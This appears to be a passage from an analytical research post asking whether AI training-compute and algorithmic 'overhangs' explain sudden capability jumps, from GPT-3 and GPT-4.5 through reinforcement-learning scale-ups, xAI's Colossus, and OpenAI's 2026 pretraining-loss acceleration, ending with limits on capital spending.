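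Davidson (2026) thinks the correction is probably small. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, he considers whether AI could improve algorithms faster and faster on a fixed amount of compute. He agrees that estimates of past progress are too high for this purpose, because compute was growing, but says the size of the error depends on how a company measures its progress. In his example, with made-up numbers, a company trains a model on 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one on 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. Matching the new model with the old algorithms would have taken 10²⁶ FLOP, so the company records a gain of about 3.3-fold. To remove the effect of growing compute, it should train a model with the new algorithms on the old 10²⁵ FLOP. If matching that model with the old algorithms would take 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the real gain is 2.5-fold.

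If algorithmic efficiency rose 2.5-fold a year instead of 3.3-fold, a 100× step with flat budgets would take about 3.8 years instead of 3.1. Davidson's correction is smaller than Forethought's mainly because it includes only one year of growth in compute, while the comparison with the LSTM includes many. He is guessing that companies compare their algorithms with recent ones, and he asks them to publish the measurements. Those measurements would also help with the larger question. In Karthik Tadepalli's model in GovAI's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, progress keeps accelerating on fixed compute in 49 percent of simulations, and the biggest source of uncertainty is how fast algorithms are becoming more efficient.

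## What did earlier sudden scale-ups achieve, from GPT-3 to reasoning models?

In July 2020, two months after OpenAI introduced GPT-3, Andy Jones (2020) argued in *Are we in an AI overhang?* that large technology companies could already afford to train a model a hundred times bigger. He used "overhang" to mean that people had for some time been able to build far more powerful AI but had not realised it. He thought GPT-3 would make this clear to them, and that Google, Facebook and others would start projects a hundred times larger within months.

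### GPT-3 and the hundredfold jump that took three years

Jones estimated that GPT-3 cost $5 million in compute and perhaps $10 million in staff. Google, Amazon and Microsoft were each spending about $20 billion a year on research and about $20 billion on capital investment. Any of them could find $1 billion for a language model once its executives stopped seeing language models as pure research and started asking when they would make a profit. Investors were already putting $2 billion at a time into Waymo, a self-driving car company whose product was much further from market.

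The $5 million figure assumed a price of about $1,000 per petaFLOPS-day, which is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day, or 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. At that price, $1 billion would buy about 280 times GPT-3's compute. Jones calculated that the best-value graphics cards could in theory lower the price to $25. He doubted anyone could reach that price in practice, because if they could, somebody would have trained a GPT-3 much sooner. But even part of the saving would have let $1 billion buy a thousand times GPT-3's compute.

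OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, 32 months after Jones's post. Epoch AI estimates that it used 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 68 times as much as GPT-3, with a 90 percent interval of about 26 to 140 times. If the run cost $80 million at cloud prices, each petaFLOPS-day cost about $330, which is between Jones's two prices. He was therefore right that a scale-up of roughly this size was affordable and would be worthwhile, but wrong about which company would do it and how soon. The usual fivefold yearly growth would have produced a 90-fold increase between GPT-3 and GPT-4, so OpenAI's largest run grew no faster than usual. GPT-4 is one of the models used to estimate that trend, so it couldn't have been very far from it, but a hundredfold jump in 2020 or 2021 would still have stood out.

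Several obstacles Jones considered turned out not to matter much. The scaling laws of the time seemed to break down at around 10,000 petaFLOPS-days, less than three times the size of GPT-3's run, but GPT-4 used 24 times that threshold and still improved. Jones also worried about short inputs, since GPT-3 could process only 2,048 tokens at once and the compute needed for longer inputs rose with the square of their length. He expected researchers to solve this, though perhaps not within months. He gave little weight to the cost of running a model a thousand times larger, which he put at $2 a page, or to the risk that competition would wipe out the profits.

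The supply of chips was a more serious obstacle. Jones estimated that the chips for GPT-3 were worth about 1 percent of Nvidia's quarterly sales to data centers. A run a hundred times larger would have needed the whole quarter's sales, and he expected several companies to attempt one at the same time. He acknowledged that Nvidia could hardly expand production in a few months, and that developers might need longer than that to learn how to connect so many chips. His own numbers fit a scale-up over years better than one over months. According to leaked data cited in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, OpenAI eventually trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips for 90 to 100 days.

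Few companies wanted to try, either. A reader of *Are we in an AI overhang?* asked why Google, whose researchers had invented the Transformer, hadn't already trained a far larger model in secret. Another reader replied that Google's AI researchers were too focused on practical products to make such a bet, while DeepMind expected to reach human-level AI by reproducing the brain one module at a time. OpenAI bet on scale because it had less money and fewer staff than DeepMind and couldn't win by DeepMind's methods. Nine months after his post, Jones still believed there was an overhang, but admitted that convincing the people who controlled the budgets was much harder than he had thought. This partly answers the old objection that developers would already have bought any useful computing power, since they may not have believed it was useful.

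GPT-4 was far more capable than GPT-3. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete half of the time, based on how long those tasks take a human. In the METR results that Epoch AI used, that length was 9 seconds for GPT-3 and over five minutes for GPT-4.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) can be used to estimate how much time a scale-up saved. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, scores 130 on it, and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI found that until the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, the best score rose by about 6 points a year. GPT-4 scored 126, about 3 points above this trend, so it arrived roughly six months early. This estimate is loose because GPT-4's true score could be anywhere from 121 to 130. GPT-4 also topped the index for about a year, longer than any model since,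 which suggests that a developer that scales up before its competitors can gain a good deal of time on them.

### GPT-4.5 and the smaller run that beat it

OpenAI's next very large pretraining run produced GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. The earlier estimates of its cluster and run length imply about 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 40 percent utilisation. That is 13 times GPT-4's training compute, with a range of 6 to 27 times. Fivefold yearly growth would have given a 23-fold increase over the same two years, so this wasn't an unusually fast scale-up either.

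GPT-4.5 scored 137.6 on the ECI, 11 points more than GPT-4. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, tmychow points out that this gain reflects two years of better methods as well as more compute, and assumes the methods improved efficiency fourfold a year. That makes a factor of 15, slightly more than the increase in compute, so perhaps half of the gain came from the larger run.

GPT-4.5 scored 2 points above the trend for models that didn't use reasoning, which put it about four months ahead. But OpenAI's first full reasoning model, o1, had already scored 142.7 in December 2024. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI's early reasoning models were based on GPT-4o and its smaller version, and that their RL took between 1 and 30 percent of the compute used for those base models. Based on Epoch's estimates for GPT-4o, o1 probably used about a tenth as much compute as GPT-4.5.

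GPT-4.5 was particularly disappointing at programming, which customers cared about. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that he thinks OpenAI considered it worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model from the previous October. In *GPT 4.5*, Lockwood also quotes an OpenAI employee who said that, starting with this model, OpenAI was "much more data bound" in some areas. Jones had thought a data shortage unlikely even for a thousandfold scale-up, roughly the size of the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4.5.

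GPT-5 followed in August 2025. Epoch AI estimates that it used 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with an interval of 2 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶. That is probably about a quarter of what GPT-4.5 used, yet GPT-5 scored 12 points higher. OpenAI made this gain in just over five months, whereas it would have taken almost two years at the pace before reasoning models.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop mainly to how little compute developers had been using for post-training, which is all training after pretraining, including RL. Until late 2024, they typically used about a hundred times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. They then found methods that made tripling post-training at least as useful as tripling pretraining. If a developer spends $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training, tripling pretraining costs another $400 million,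 while tripling post-training costs another $4 million. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the new methods could also match the old performance with a tenth of the pretraining compute, though the figure depends on the benchmark.

OpenAI didn't apply the new methods to GPT-4.5 because it didn't have time to scale them up to a model that large. RL on a bigger model is slower and costs more, because the model has to attempt every task many times, and OpenAI would also have needed more good training tasks. It was under pressure to release a better model soon, because Anthropic's models were ahead at programming and people had been expecting a model called GPT-5 since November 2023. Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 probably began as an attempt to build GPT-5.

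OpenAI was also short of chips. Josh You estimated that it had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, and that a pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have needed at least 200,000 of them for months. By one estimate, serving customers already used 44 percent of its compute. He told Transformer that tying up so many chips on one run "would be pretty irresponsible".

The two explanations imply different things about overhang. If chips were the main problem, OpenAI was already using about as much compute as it could spare. If post-training was a better use of the money, OpenAI was leaving larger pretraining runs for later while its supply of chips kept growing. Epoch AI thought both explanations were true. It warned in September 2025 that growth in training compute could return "with a vengeance" because construction had continued.

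### Reinforcement learning, scaled up from almost nothing

The rapid growth of RL in 2024 and 2025 was close to a pure case of training overhang. A developer whose RL uses 1 percent as much compute as pretraining can scale RL up a hundredfold, to match pretraining, while only doubling its total training compute, so it needs hardly any new chips. Epoch AI cites an estimate that post-training compute could grow tenfold every four months, which would close a hundredfold gap in eight months. It estimates that OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, used about 10 percent as much compute for RL as for pretraining. A slide at the launch of xAI's Grok 4 that July implied 100 percent, though Epoch AI thinks the real figure was between 10 and 100 percent.

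Capabilities improved faster with the first reasoning models in September 2024, when the trend in the best ECI score rose from 6 points a year to 14. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI put the change in April 2024, with an interval that ended in August, before any reasoning model was on sale. That early date is probably a result of the method rather than evidence against RL as the cause. The analysis fitted two lines that had to meet, so it could not represent a sudden jump. If we extend the separate trends for models with and without reasoning, they cross in February 2024, seven months before the first reasoning model came out. A fit that requires the lines to meet will therefore tend to put the change too early.

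Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the acceleration more carefully. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data on four measures of capability and checked how well each predicted later results, mainly over the following six months. On three of the measures (the ECI, METR's task lengths and an index of mathematics benchmarks), separate straight lines for models with and without reasoning predicted best. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the tests are better evidence that progress sped up than of how much it sped up.

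The fourth measure, based on a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted it best. One possible reason is that models taking this test get five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and developers haven't concentrated on training for such conditions. An acceleration may also exist but be hard to detect, since there was only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answers and RL therefore works well, so they are weak evidence about tasks such as legal advice or management.

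Reasoning models also use much more computing for each answer, and Epoch AI couldn't separate the effect of this from the effect of more RL.

One could suspect that the benchmarks had changed rather than the models. But then all the companies' scores should have sped up together, and the best scores that OpenAI and Anthropic had reached by each date show that they didn't:

| Best ECI score by the end of | OpenAI | Anthropic |
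|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 129.1 | 130.0 |
| December 2024 | 142.7 | 134.3 |
| February 2025 | 142.7 | 141.8 |
| August 2025 | 150.0 | 144.4 |
| February 2026 | 156.2 | 155.0 |
| August 2026 | 161.7 | 162.5 |

OpenAI's score jumped in late 2024, when it released its reasoning model o1. Anthropic's jumped in February 2025, when it released its own first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both jumps were much bigger than the uncertainty in individual scores, which is two or three points. Anthropic's score then rose by less than 3 points in six months and by more than 10 in the next six.

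The later burst at Anthropic needs a different explanation. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* considers several explanations for the strong programming results of Anthropic's Claude Mythos in 2026. The company had been behind and may just have caught up. Or it may have increased its training compute unusually sharply, since Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor. Todd notes that such an increase makes capabilities arrive sooner, but that the company can't keep repeating it.

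When reasoning models appeared, their trend was already almost 5 points above the old one, or about nine months of progress at the old pace. If the old trend had continued, the best score in June 2026 would have been about 144 instead of 162, a difference of nearly three years at that pace. This estimate is an upper limit on the effect of the RL scale-up, because it counts everything that improved after 2024 as an effect of RL. Developers might also have found other ways to speed up if the RL scale-up hadn't worked.

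The faster pace lasted longer than a simple overhang would predict. In September 2025, Epoch AI expected RL to use as much compute as pretraining within about a year, after which RL compute could grow only as fast as the whole budget. Every record-setting reasoning model up to June 2026 stayed within about 2 points of the same straight line. The original hundredfold increase could hardly have sustained that pace by itself. Larger data centers and better training tasks probably helped, and by 2026 OpenAI's pretraining was also improving unusually quickly.

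### xAI had the chips but not the lead

xAI came closest to the sudden increase in pretraining that Jones had imagined. It built the first Colossus data center in just over four months, and Epoch AI estimates that its training compute then rose from 3.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Grok 2 to 4.6 × 10²⁶ for Grok 3. That is a 15-fold increase in well under a year, while ordinary growth would have needed about 20 months. Grok 4, in July 2025, probably used the same pretraining as Grok 3 with much more RL on top.

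The compute helped xAI catch up. In December 2024, Grok 2 scored 131 on the ECI, about 10 points below the trend for reasoning models, which put it more than eight months behind. Grok 3 reached 139, and Grok 4 reached 147, which was only 2 points below the trend and less than two months behind. In seven months, xAI had gained almost seven months on the leading companies. Some of this gain must have come from adopting reasoning, as everyone else was doing, and a company that is behind can also copy methods that others have shown to work.

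But xAI never took the lead. OpenAI's o3 had matched Grok 4's score three months earlier, and GPT-5 beat Grok 4 by 3 points a month later with perhaps an eighth of the training compute. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Transformer that xAI had "kind of tried to brute force their way to a result", adding that spending money is easier than developing algorithms. By August 2026 xAI had fallen back again, although it owned the largest AI data center in the world. Its Grok 4.6 scored 156, about 8 points below the trend and roughly level with an OpenAI model from six months before.

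At the end of 2025, xAI had only about a third as much computing power as OpenAI. It had put an unusually large share of its chips into one run, which left fewer for the experiments that make up most of research spending at other labs. We therefore can't tell from the comparison whether xAI lacked good researchers or only the compute they needed. The comparison does suggest that making the final run 15 times larger brings a smaller gain if the research behind it doesn't grow as well.

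Having few customers might have helped xAI. In 2025, Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware trends, expected that in early 2026 xAI could offer all its users a very large model at a reasonable speed and price, while OpenAI would have to ration access or charge more. xAI could also have used its spare chips for a still larger training run. Instead it rented all of Colossus 1 to Anthropic, which had more customers than it could easily serve. xAI evidently valued the rent more than anything it expected to get from training on those chips itself.

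## Was OpenAI's 2026 acceleration in pretraining the release of an overhang?

It probably was, in large part. Apart from GPT-4.5, OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly improved between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5.2 in December 2025, although the company's computing power was growing about fourfold a year. In 2026 the loss fell quickly. We'd expect this if OpenAI had finally used its extra chips, and the better methods its researchers had found in the meantime, for larger pretraining runs. But other explanations are possible, and OpenAI has published too little to rule them out.

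The data come from *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. He argues that a model's intelligence comes mainly from learning to predict a very large body of data, and that most other techniques only harness that intelligence. He wants AI companies to compare their models' losses and use them in shared safety standards, and he thought this goal justified showing competitors where OpenAI stood.

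### Thirteen models and two straight lines

Pachocki reports log-perplexity, another name for pretraining loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". A tester gives the model the first three words and takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigns to "chocolate". Log-perplexity is the average of this value over every token in the test data. OpenAI's test data are a fixed set of its own code that it kept out of training.

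overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of the values. The last column converts each one into the typical (geometric mean) probability that the model gave to the correct next token.

| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% |
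| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two connected straight lines to the pretraining losses of the 13 models, with a bend in February 2026 (*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR, 2026). Loss fell by 0.022 a year before the bend and 0.156 a year after it, which is 7.1 times as fast. They left out an unreleased internal model with a lower loss than any of the released ones. Other ways of fitting the trend give a speedup of four to ten times, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll (*METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026).

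Progress before 2026 was uneven, although the first line makes it look slow but steady. Loss fell by about 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, in at most 15 months, and then stayed nearly flat. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses. The exception is GPT-4.5, the very large model of February 2025, which had about the same loss as GPT-5.5 did more than a year later. So the first part of the 2026 fall only brought OpenAI's regular models to a loss that GPT-4.5 had already reached.

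### What the scaling law would predict

Under the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues, loss should fall by less each year if effective compute grows by the same factor every year. This is because every tenfold increase removes about 30 percent of the remaining loss above the floor. Suppose a company's loss starts at 0.90, the floor is 0.50, and effective compute grows 15-fold a year (fivefold from training compute and threefold from algorithms). Its loss would be 0.76 after one year, 0.67 after two and 0.61 after three, so the yearly falls would be about 0.14, 0.09 and 0.06.

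A curve that suddenly gets seven times steeper therefore needs an explanation, but the part that looks strange is the pace before 2026. OpenAI's actual pace in 2026, a fall of 0.156 a year, is close to the first year's fall in this example. The floor of 0.50 is a guess, but floors from 0.30 to 0.60 give first-year falls from about 0.20 to 0.10, and the actual pace is near the middle of that range. With a floor of 0.50, the earlier fall of 0.022 a year corresponds to effective compute growing less than 1.5-fold a year.

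This comparison is rough because Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their law to ordinary text, and loss on OpenAI's code may respond differently to compute. It still suggests we should ask why OpenAI's loss stayed flat for so long, as well as why it fell.

OpenAI's pretraining researchers may have made progress during the three years when the loss stayed flat. A company can use a better method to get a lower loss, or to get the same loss from a smaller model that costs less to run. If OpenAI mostly did the second, it was accumulating methods that could lower the loss as soon as it trained a large model again.

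### Explanations and their predictions

| Explanation | What the 2026 models should look like | What should happen next |
|---|---|---|
| Much larger training runs | As good as earlier methods would have made them with the same compute | The fall slows when OpenAI has no more chips to move into pretraining |
| Better methods that OpenAI had not yet used at full size | Better than earlier methods would have made them with the same compute | The fall slows when the backlog runs out |
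| AI-assisted research | Also better for their compute, with most of the new methods dating from after AI became useful to researchers | Loss keeps falling faster than it used to |
| A measurement artefact | Little or no acceleration on other data | Nothing in particular |

In the first two cases OpenAI was releasing an overhang, one of computing power and the other of algorithms. These overhangs are hard to separate because some methods, like the Transformer, help more in larger runs. A company that adopted such a method and enlarged its run at the same time would get some benefit that neither change would have produced alone.

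### The argument that OpenAI was catching up

gw (2026) makes the fullest case for an overhang in *gw's Shortform*, a set of comments on the forum LessWrong. gw thinks that information already public explains most of the acceleration. The argument starts from OpenAI's failure to scale up pretraining for two years, which gw treats as common knowledge. A model codenamed Spud followed in about March 2026, close to the bend in METR's graph. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once.

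The timing of the next models also fits an overhang. From the labels on OpenAI's chart, gw guesses that GPT-6.2 Astra, or an internal model built on the same pretraining, came five to six months after Spud. Outsiders usually estimate that a company's largest runs take three to four months. OpenAI would therefore have had time to fix its pretraining problems, apply two years of ordinary human research, and then do a few progressively larger runs, perhaps overlapping, on computing power that had built up in the meantime. gw doesn't claim this definitely happened, but calls it "the null hypothesis to beat" and thinks METR was wrong to leave it out.

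The sizes are plausible too. How much more effective compute OpenAI needed to get from 0.91 to 0.76 depends on the floor:

increase needed = ((0.91 − floor) / (0.76 − floor))^(1 / 0.154)

This gives a required increase of about sixfold for a floor of 0.30, 19-fold for 0.50 and 74-fold for 0.60. OpenAI's computing power grew 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, and two years of algorithmic progress at threefold a year would contribute another factor of nine, for a total of about 150-fold. OpenAI couldn't have put all of its new chips into pretraining, but that total is large enough that it wouldn't have needed to, even with the highest floor.

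GPT-4.5 is the best evidence for a training overhang. With that model, OpenAI had already shown that about 13 times GPT-4's compute could produce a much lower loss. It then went back to smaller runs because post-training was a better use of its chips. OpenAI could still do a larger run, which would take a smaller share of its compute as more data centers came online.

GPT-4.5 is also a problem for gw's version of the story, because OpenAI had already scaled up pretraining to make it. It would be more accurate to say that OpenAI couldn't yet turn a model of that size into a good product. Brockman's remark is weak evidence too, since executives like to describe a new model as the result of years of work. And loss was already improving with GPT-5.3, which came out in early February, about a month before Spud.

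### Could the acceleration be an artefact?

Toby Ord suspected that the shape of OpenAI's graph was an artefact of the measurement. *Don't Worry About the Vase* doubts this but takes the possibility seriously, because OpenAI says it held out only a small amount of data. One specific worry is that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The newer tokenizer has about twice as many possible tokens, so it can often represent the same text with fewer.

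That would raise the average. If a model's losses over 100 tokens add up to 91, its average is 0.91. If a new tokenizer covers the same text in 95 tokens and an equally good model's losses still add up to 91, the average is 0.96. Unless OpenAI corrected for the change, its graph understates how much pretraining improved after GPT-4. The change could therefore explain part of the flat stretch, but not the fall in 2026, unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

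Critics have also objected to testing on code, because developers have trained recent models more heavily on it. A model could get better at predicting code without improving as much at anything else. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, checked this with 19 open-weight models. He measured their losses on code, web text and a mixture of other data, all written after the models' training data ended. Models that did well on one kind of data generally did well on the others, so the choice of code probably matters little. But he couldn't test OpenAI's models, and OpenAI's own code could be a special case. If its recent models wrote some of the held-out code, later models trained on similar output would predict it unusually well.

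Release dates can distort the slope too. METR's graph dates each model by when OpenAI released it, not when its pretraining ended. If one model was released eight months after pretraining and the next only two months after, the improvement between them would seem to have taken six months less than it did. Several models may also share the same pretraining, so there could be very few separate large runs behind the 2026 line. These problems make the sevenfold figure uncertain, but they seem unlikely to have produced the whole acceleration.

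### How much could AI-assisted research have done?

The best outside evidence on AI-assisted research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which covers Anthropic rather than OpenAI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to three times as fast. METR thought that AI doing AI research was probably responsible for most of the speed-up. But METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence could be interpreted in more than one way.

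Even if AI had doubled the speed of OpenAI's research as well, that would explain only a small part of the change in loss. Algorithmic efficiency would improve ninefold a year instead of threefold, and effective compute would grow 45-fold instead of 15-fold. In the earlier example with a floor of 0.50, loss would then fall by 0.18 in the first year instead of 0.14, a speedup of about 30 percent rather than sevenfold.

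AI's help with research also came too late to explain the start of the acceleration. If pretraining takes three or four months, the researchers behind a model released in February 2026 had to choose its methods by the autumn of 2025, when METR thinks the speed-up at Anthropic was only beginning. AI could have contributed much more to the later models. But Pachocki says an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come "as soon as 2027", following the one in mathematics. He would hardly say that if he thought AI had already caused most of the fall in 2026.

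Even Anthropic's acceleration may have other explanations. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong page begun in 2024, observes that OpenAI's capability scores started rising about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. If AI-assisted research had caused a second general acceleration, we might expect the leading companies to be improving at four times the original rate by now, but each seems to have sped up only once. nostalgebraist suggests that large-scale RL caused both changes and came later at Anthropic.

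dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph of Anthropic's progress without the Sonnet models, the company's mid-sized line. A sudden jump with the first Mythos model, followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before, fits the data quite well. On that reading a single large model produced part of the speed-up, and AI-assisted research may be responsible for some of the rest. With so few models, both readings of the graph are possible.

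### Anthropic's curve is less dramatic

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026), in response to Pachocki's. According to Techkoll, METR found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than in OpenAI's curve. METR thinks this may be partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling. The two companies used different test data, so only the shapes of their curves can be compared directly.

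This is roughly what the catch-up explanation predicts, because a company that kept improving its pretraining through 2024 and 2025 would have had less of a backlog to release. The comparison also makes an artefact less likely, because a quirk of OpenAI's code or tokenizer wouldn't make Anthropic's loss fall faster.

If Anthropic sped up without having fallen behind, catching up can't fully explain OpenAI's acceleration, and something that affected both companies must have contributed. AI-assisted research is one possibility. Compute is another, since Anthropic's spending on computing was growing about fourfold each year and Mythos may have been an unusually large model. RL is an unlikely cause, even if nostalgebraist is right about capability scores, because it comes after pretraining and so doesn't affect pretraining loss.

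### Capability scores did not speed up

Although loss began to fall seven times faster, OpenAI's models have not improved much faster on general measures of capability. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, GPT-5.2 Pro, from December 2025, scores 155.1, and GPT-5.4 Pro, from March 2026, scores 158.6. OpenAI's best score rose by 6.2 points in the six months to the end of February 2026 and by 5.5 points in the next six. Techkoll reports that METR found no break in this index or in its own capability index when loss began to fall quickly.

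METR researchers offered a possible explanation on 5 December, in a short note that they describe as less carefully reviewed than METR's full reports. Models differ in their base-model loss and in how well they use many output tokens, for example to reason through a problem before answering. Improving either raises scores on capability tests. OpenAI's models may have improved mostly in their use of output tokens at some times and mostly in base-model loss at others.

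GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 show how large the second effect can be. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that they had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, a difference due mostly to RL. Techkoll reports that Kaplan also says large-scale RL in general raised capabilities a great deal but hardly changed loss.

Ivanov tried to separate the two effects in open models. He predicted each reasoning model's capability score from its release date and its base model's loss. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the 13.3 points a year by which the best open models improved. The other half presumably came from lower loss.

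If this holds for OpenAI, the rapid fall in loss should have made its capability scores rise faster, unless progress in post-training slowed at the same time. It may have slowed, since Epoch AI expected RL to run out of room for rapid growth in about 2026. In that case, the release of a pretraining overhang would have kept capabilities rising at their earlier pace while the RL overhang ran out. This would also help explain why the faster trend that began with reasoning models has lasted so long.

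Alternatively, the indices may not capture all of the improvement. The model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics, and an index that averages many tests might rise only a few points as a result.

### A single catch-up or a lasting change?

The next year of loss data will help to tell a single catch-up from a lasting change, but less than one might hope. If OpenAI used up its overhang in 2026, its training compute can't grow much faster than the supply of chips for long. Suppose it grows 2.5-fold a year, while algorithms improve threefold. The table shows how far loss would then fall in a year from 0.76, and how far if AI had permanently doubled the speed of algorithmic progress:

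| Scenario | Growth in effective compute | Fall in a year, floor 0.50 | Fall in a year, floor 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch-up is over | 7.5-fold | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| AI has doubled algorithmic progress | 22.5-fold | 0.10 | 0.17 |

With a floor of 0.50, loss would fall more slowly than in 2026 in both scenarios, so a slowdown alone wouldn't show that AI-assisted research had stopped helping. With a floor of 0.30, a doubling of algorithmic progress would keep loss falling at about its 2026 pace. If loss fell by another 0.156 in the next year, a floor of 0.50 would imply that effective compute had grown almost 400-fold, which would be very strong evidence of a lasting change. A floor of 0.30 would imply only 15-fold growth, which is the ordinary trend. A good estimate of the floor would therefore be almost as useful as another year of data.

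Raschka would like to see the same graph with training FLOP instead of dates on the horizontal axis, which would help more than anything else OpenAI could easily publish. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 reached similar losses. If they also used similar amounts of compute, then better methods contributed little and OpenAI mostly returned to larger runs. If GPT-5.5 needed only a tenth as much compute, then methods became ten times more compute-efficient between the two models.

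Even that graph couldn't show whether people or AI had found the better methods. OpenAI would also have to say when its researchers discovered each of the main improvements and how much AI contributed. If most of the improvements date from 2024 and early 2025, they were a backlog that OpenAI can release only once. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) already examines the company's use of AI agents, the number of experiments it runs and the amount of code it changes. If AI caused the faster fall in loss, improvements in training efficiency should have become more frequent as all three grew.

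A lasting speed-up might depend on growing compute. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes METR's findings at Anthropic as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating on a fixed amount of compute. Research there had sped up about twofold without a shortage of compute for experiments, but he thinks a shortage could still slow it later. OpenAI's loss curve can't show whether progress would keep accelerating on fixed compute, because OpenAI's compute was growing throughout.

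## How far can capital carry the growth, and what happens to progress when it stops?

Training budgets have been growing much faster than the economy, and they can't do that for long. At 2.4-fold a year, the lower of the two estimated growth rates, a $1 billion run becomes a $1 trillion run in about eight years:

log 1,000 / log 2.4 ≈ 7.9 years

If the cost of a training run grew 3.5-fold a year, it would rise from $1 billion to $1 trillion in about five and a half years. A trillion-dollar run would cost about 3 percent of the United States' GDP of roughly $30 trillion, around four times NASA's share at the peak of the Apollo programme. After another five years of 2.4-fold annual growth, a single run would cost more than the American economy produces in a year.

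Total spending on AI will probably reach its limit before training budgets do. A handful of hyperscalers will invest about $800 billion in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027, according to *The AI boom is facing another supply crunch* (Ma, 2026). The 2026 figure is already 2.6 percent of American GDP, although the companies spend some of it abroad. If this investment kept growing 70 percent a year while the economy grew 5 percent, it would reach 10 percent of GDP in less than three years. After that, a developer could still enlarge its training runs by giving them a larger share of its compute. OpenAI's final runs used only about a tenth of its research and development compute in 2024, so in principle they could have grown 2.4-fold a year for two and a half years without any increase in that total.

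### An early forecast of the limit

Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, worked out how long developers could afford the tenfold yearly growth in compute that OpenAI had just measured. He put the cost of AlphaGo Zero, including the experiments before the final run, at about $10 million. The price of computing was falling tenfold every four to twelve years, so the cost of the largest run was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Carey supposed that a technology company could spend at most $20 billion on one experiment, about the yearly research budget of Amazon or Google. For the US government he assumed $200 billion, or 1 percent of GDP, which is what the Manhattan Project took at its peak. The time left was then

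years left = log₁₀(ceiling / $10 million) × (1.1 to 1.4)

which gives about four years for a company and five or six for the government. Specialised chips that made computing a thousand times cheaper would add three or four more. Carey concluded that the trend could last for at most 3.5 to 10 years.

The trend ended almost at once, though not for lack of money. *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening* counts less than one doubling in the size of the largest run between 2018 and 2021, compared with about ten in the three years before. Staying on the trend would have required training a model with about 100 times GPT-3's compute. GPT-3 may have cost $5 million to $12 million, so that run would have cost roughly $0.5 billion to $1.2 billion, far below Carey's ceiling for a company.

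Carey described his figures as upper bounds, so the trend's early end doesn't refute them. But it does show that the most companies can afford is a poor guide to what they will spend. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) found that the cost of final training runs grew about threefold a year between 2009 and 2022, whereas Carey's assumptions imply growth of five- to eightfold. On his trend, the largest run would have cost more than $20 billion by the time GPT-4 came out in 2023, but training GPT-4 cost perhaps $80 million.

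The ceiling has also risen. Carey based it on 2018 research budgets, and Meta alone is now on course for $140 billion of capital spending in one year. How much companies will invest depends on what they expect to earn, and those expectations have risen greatly.

### Where the money comes from

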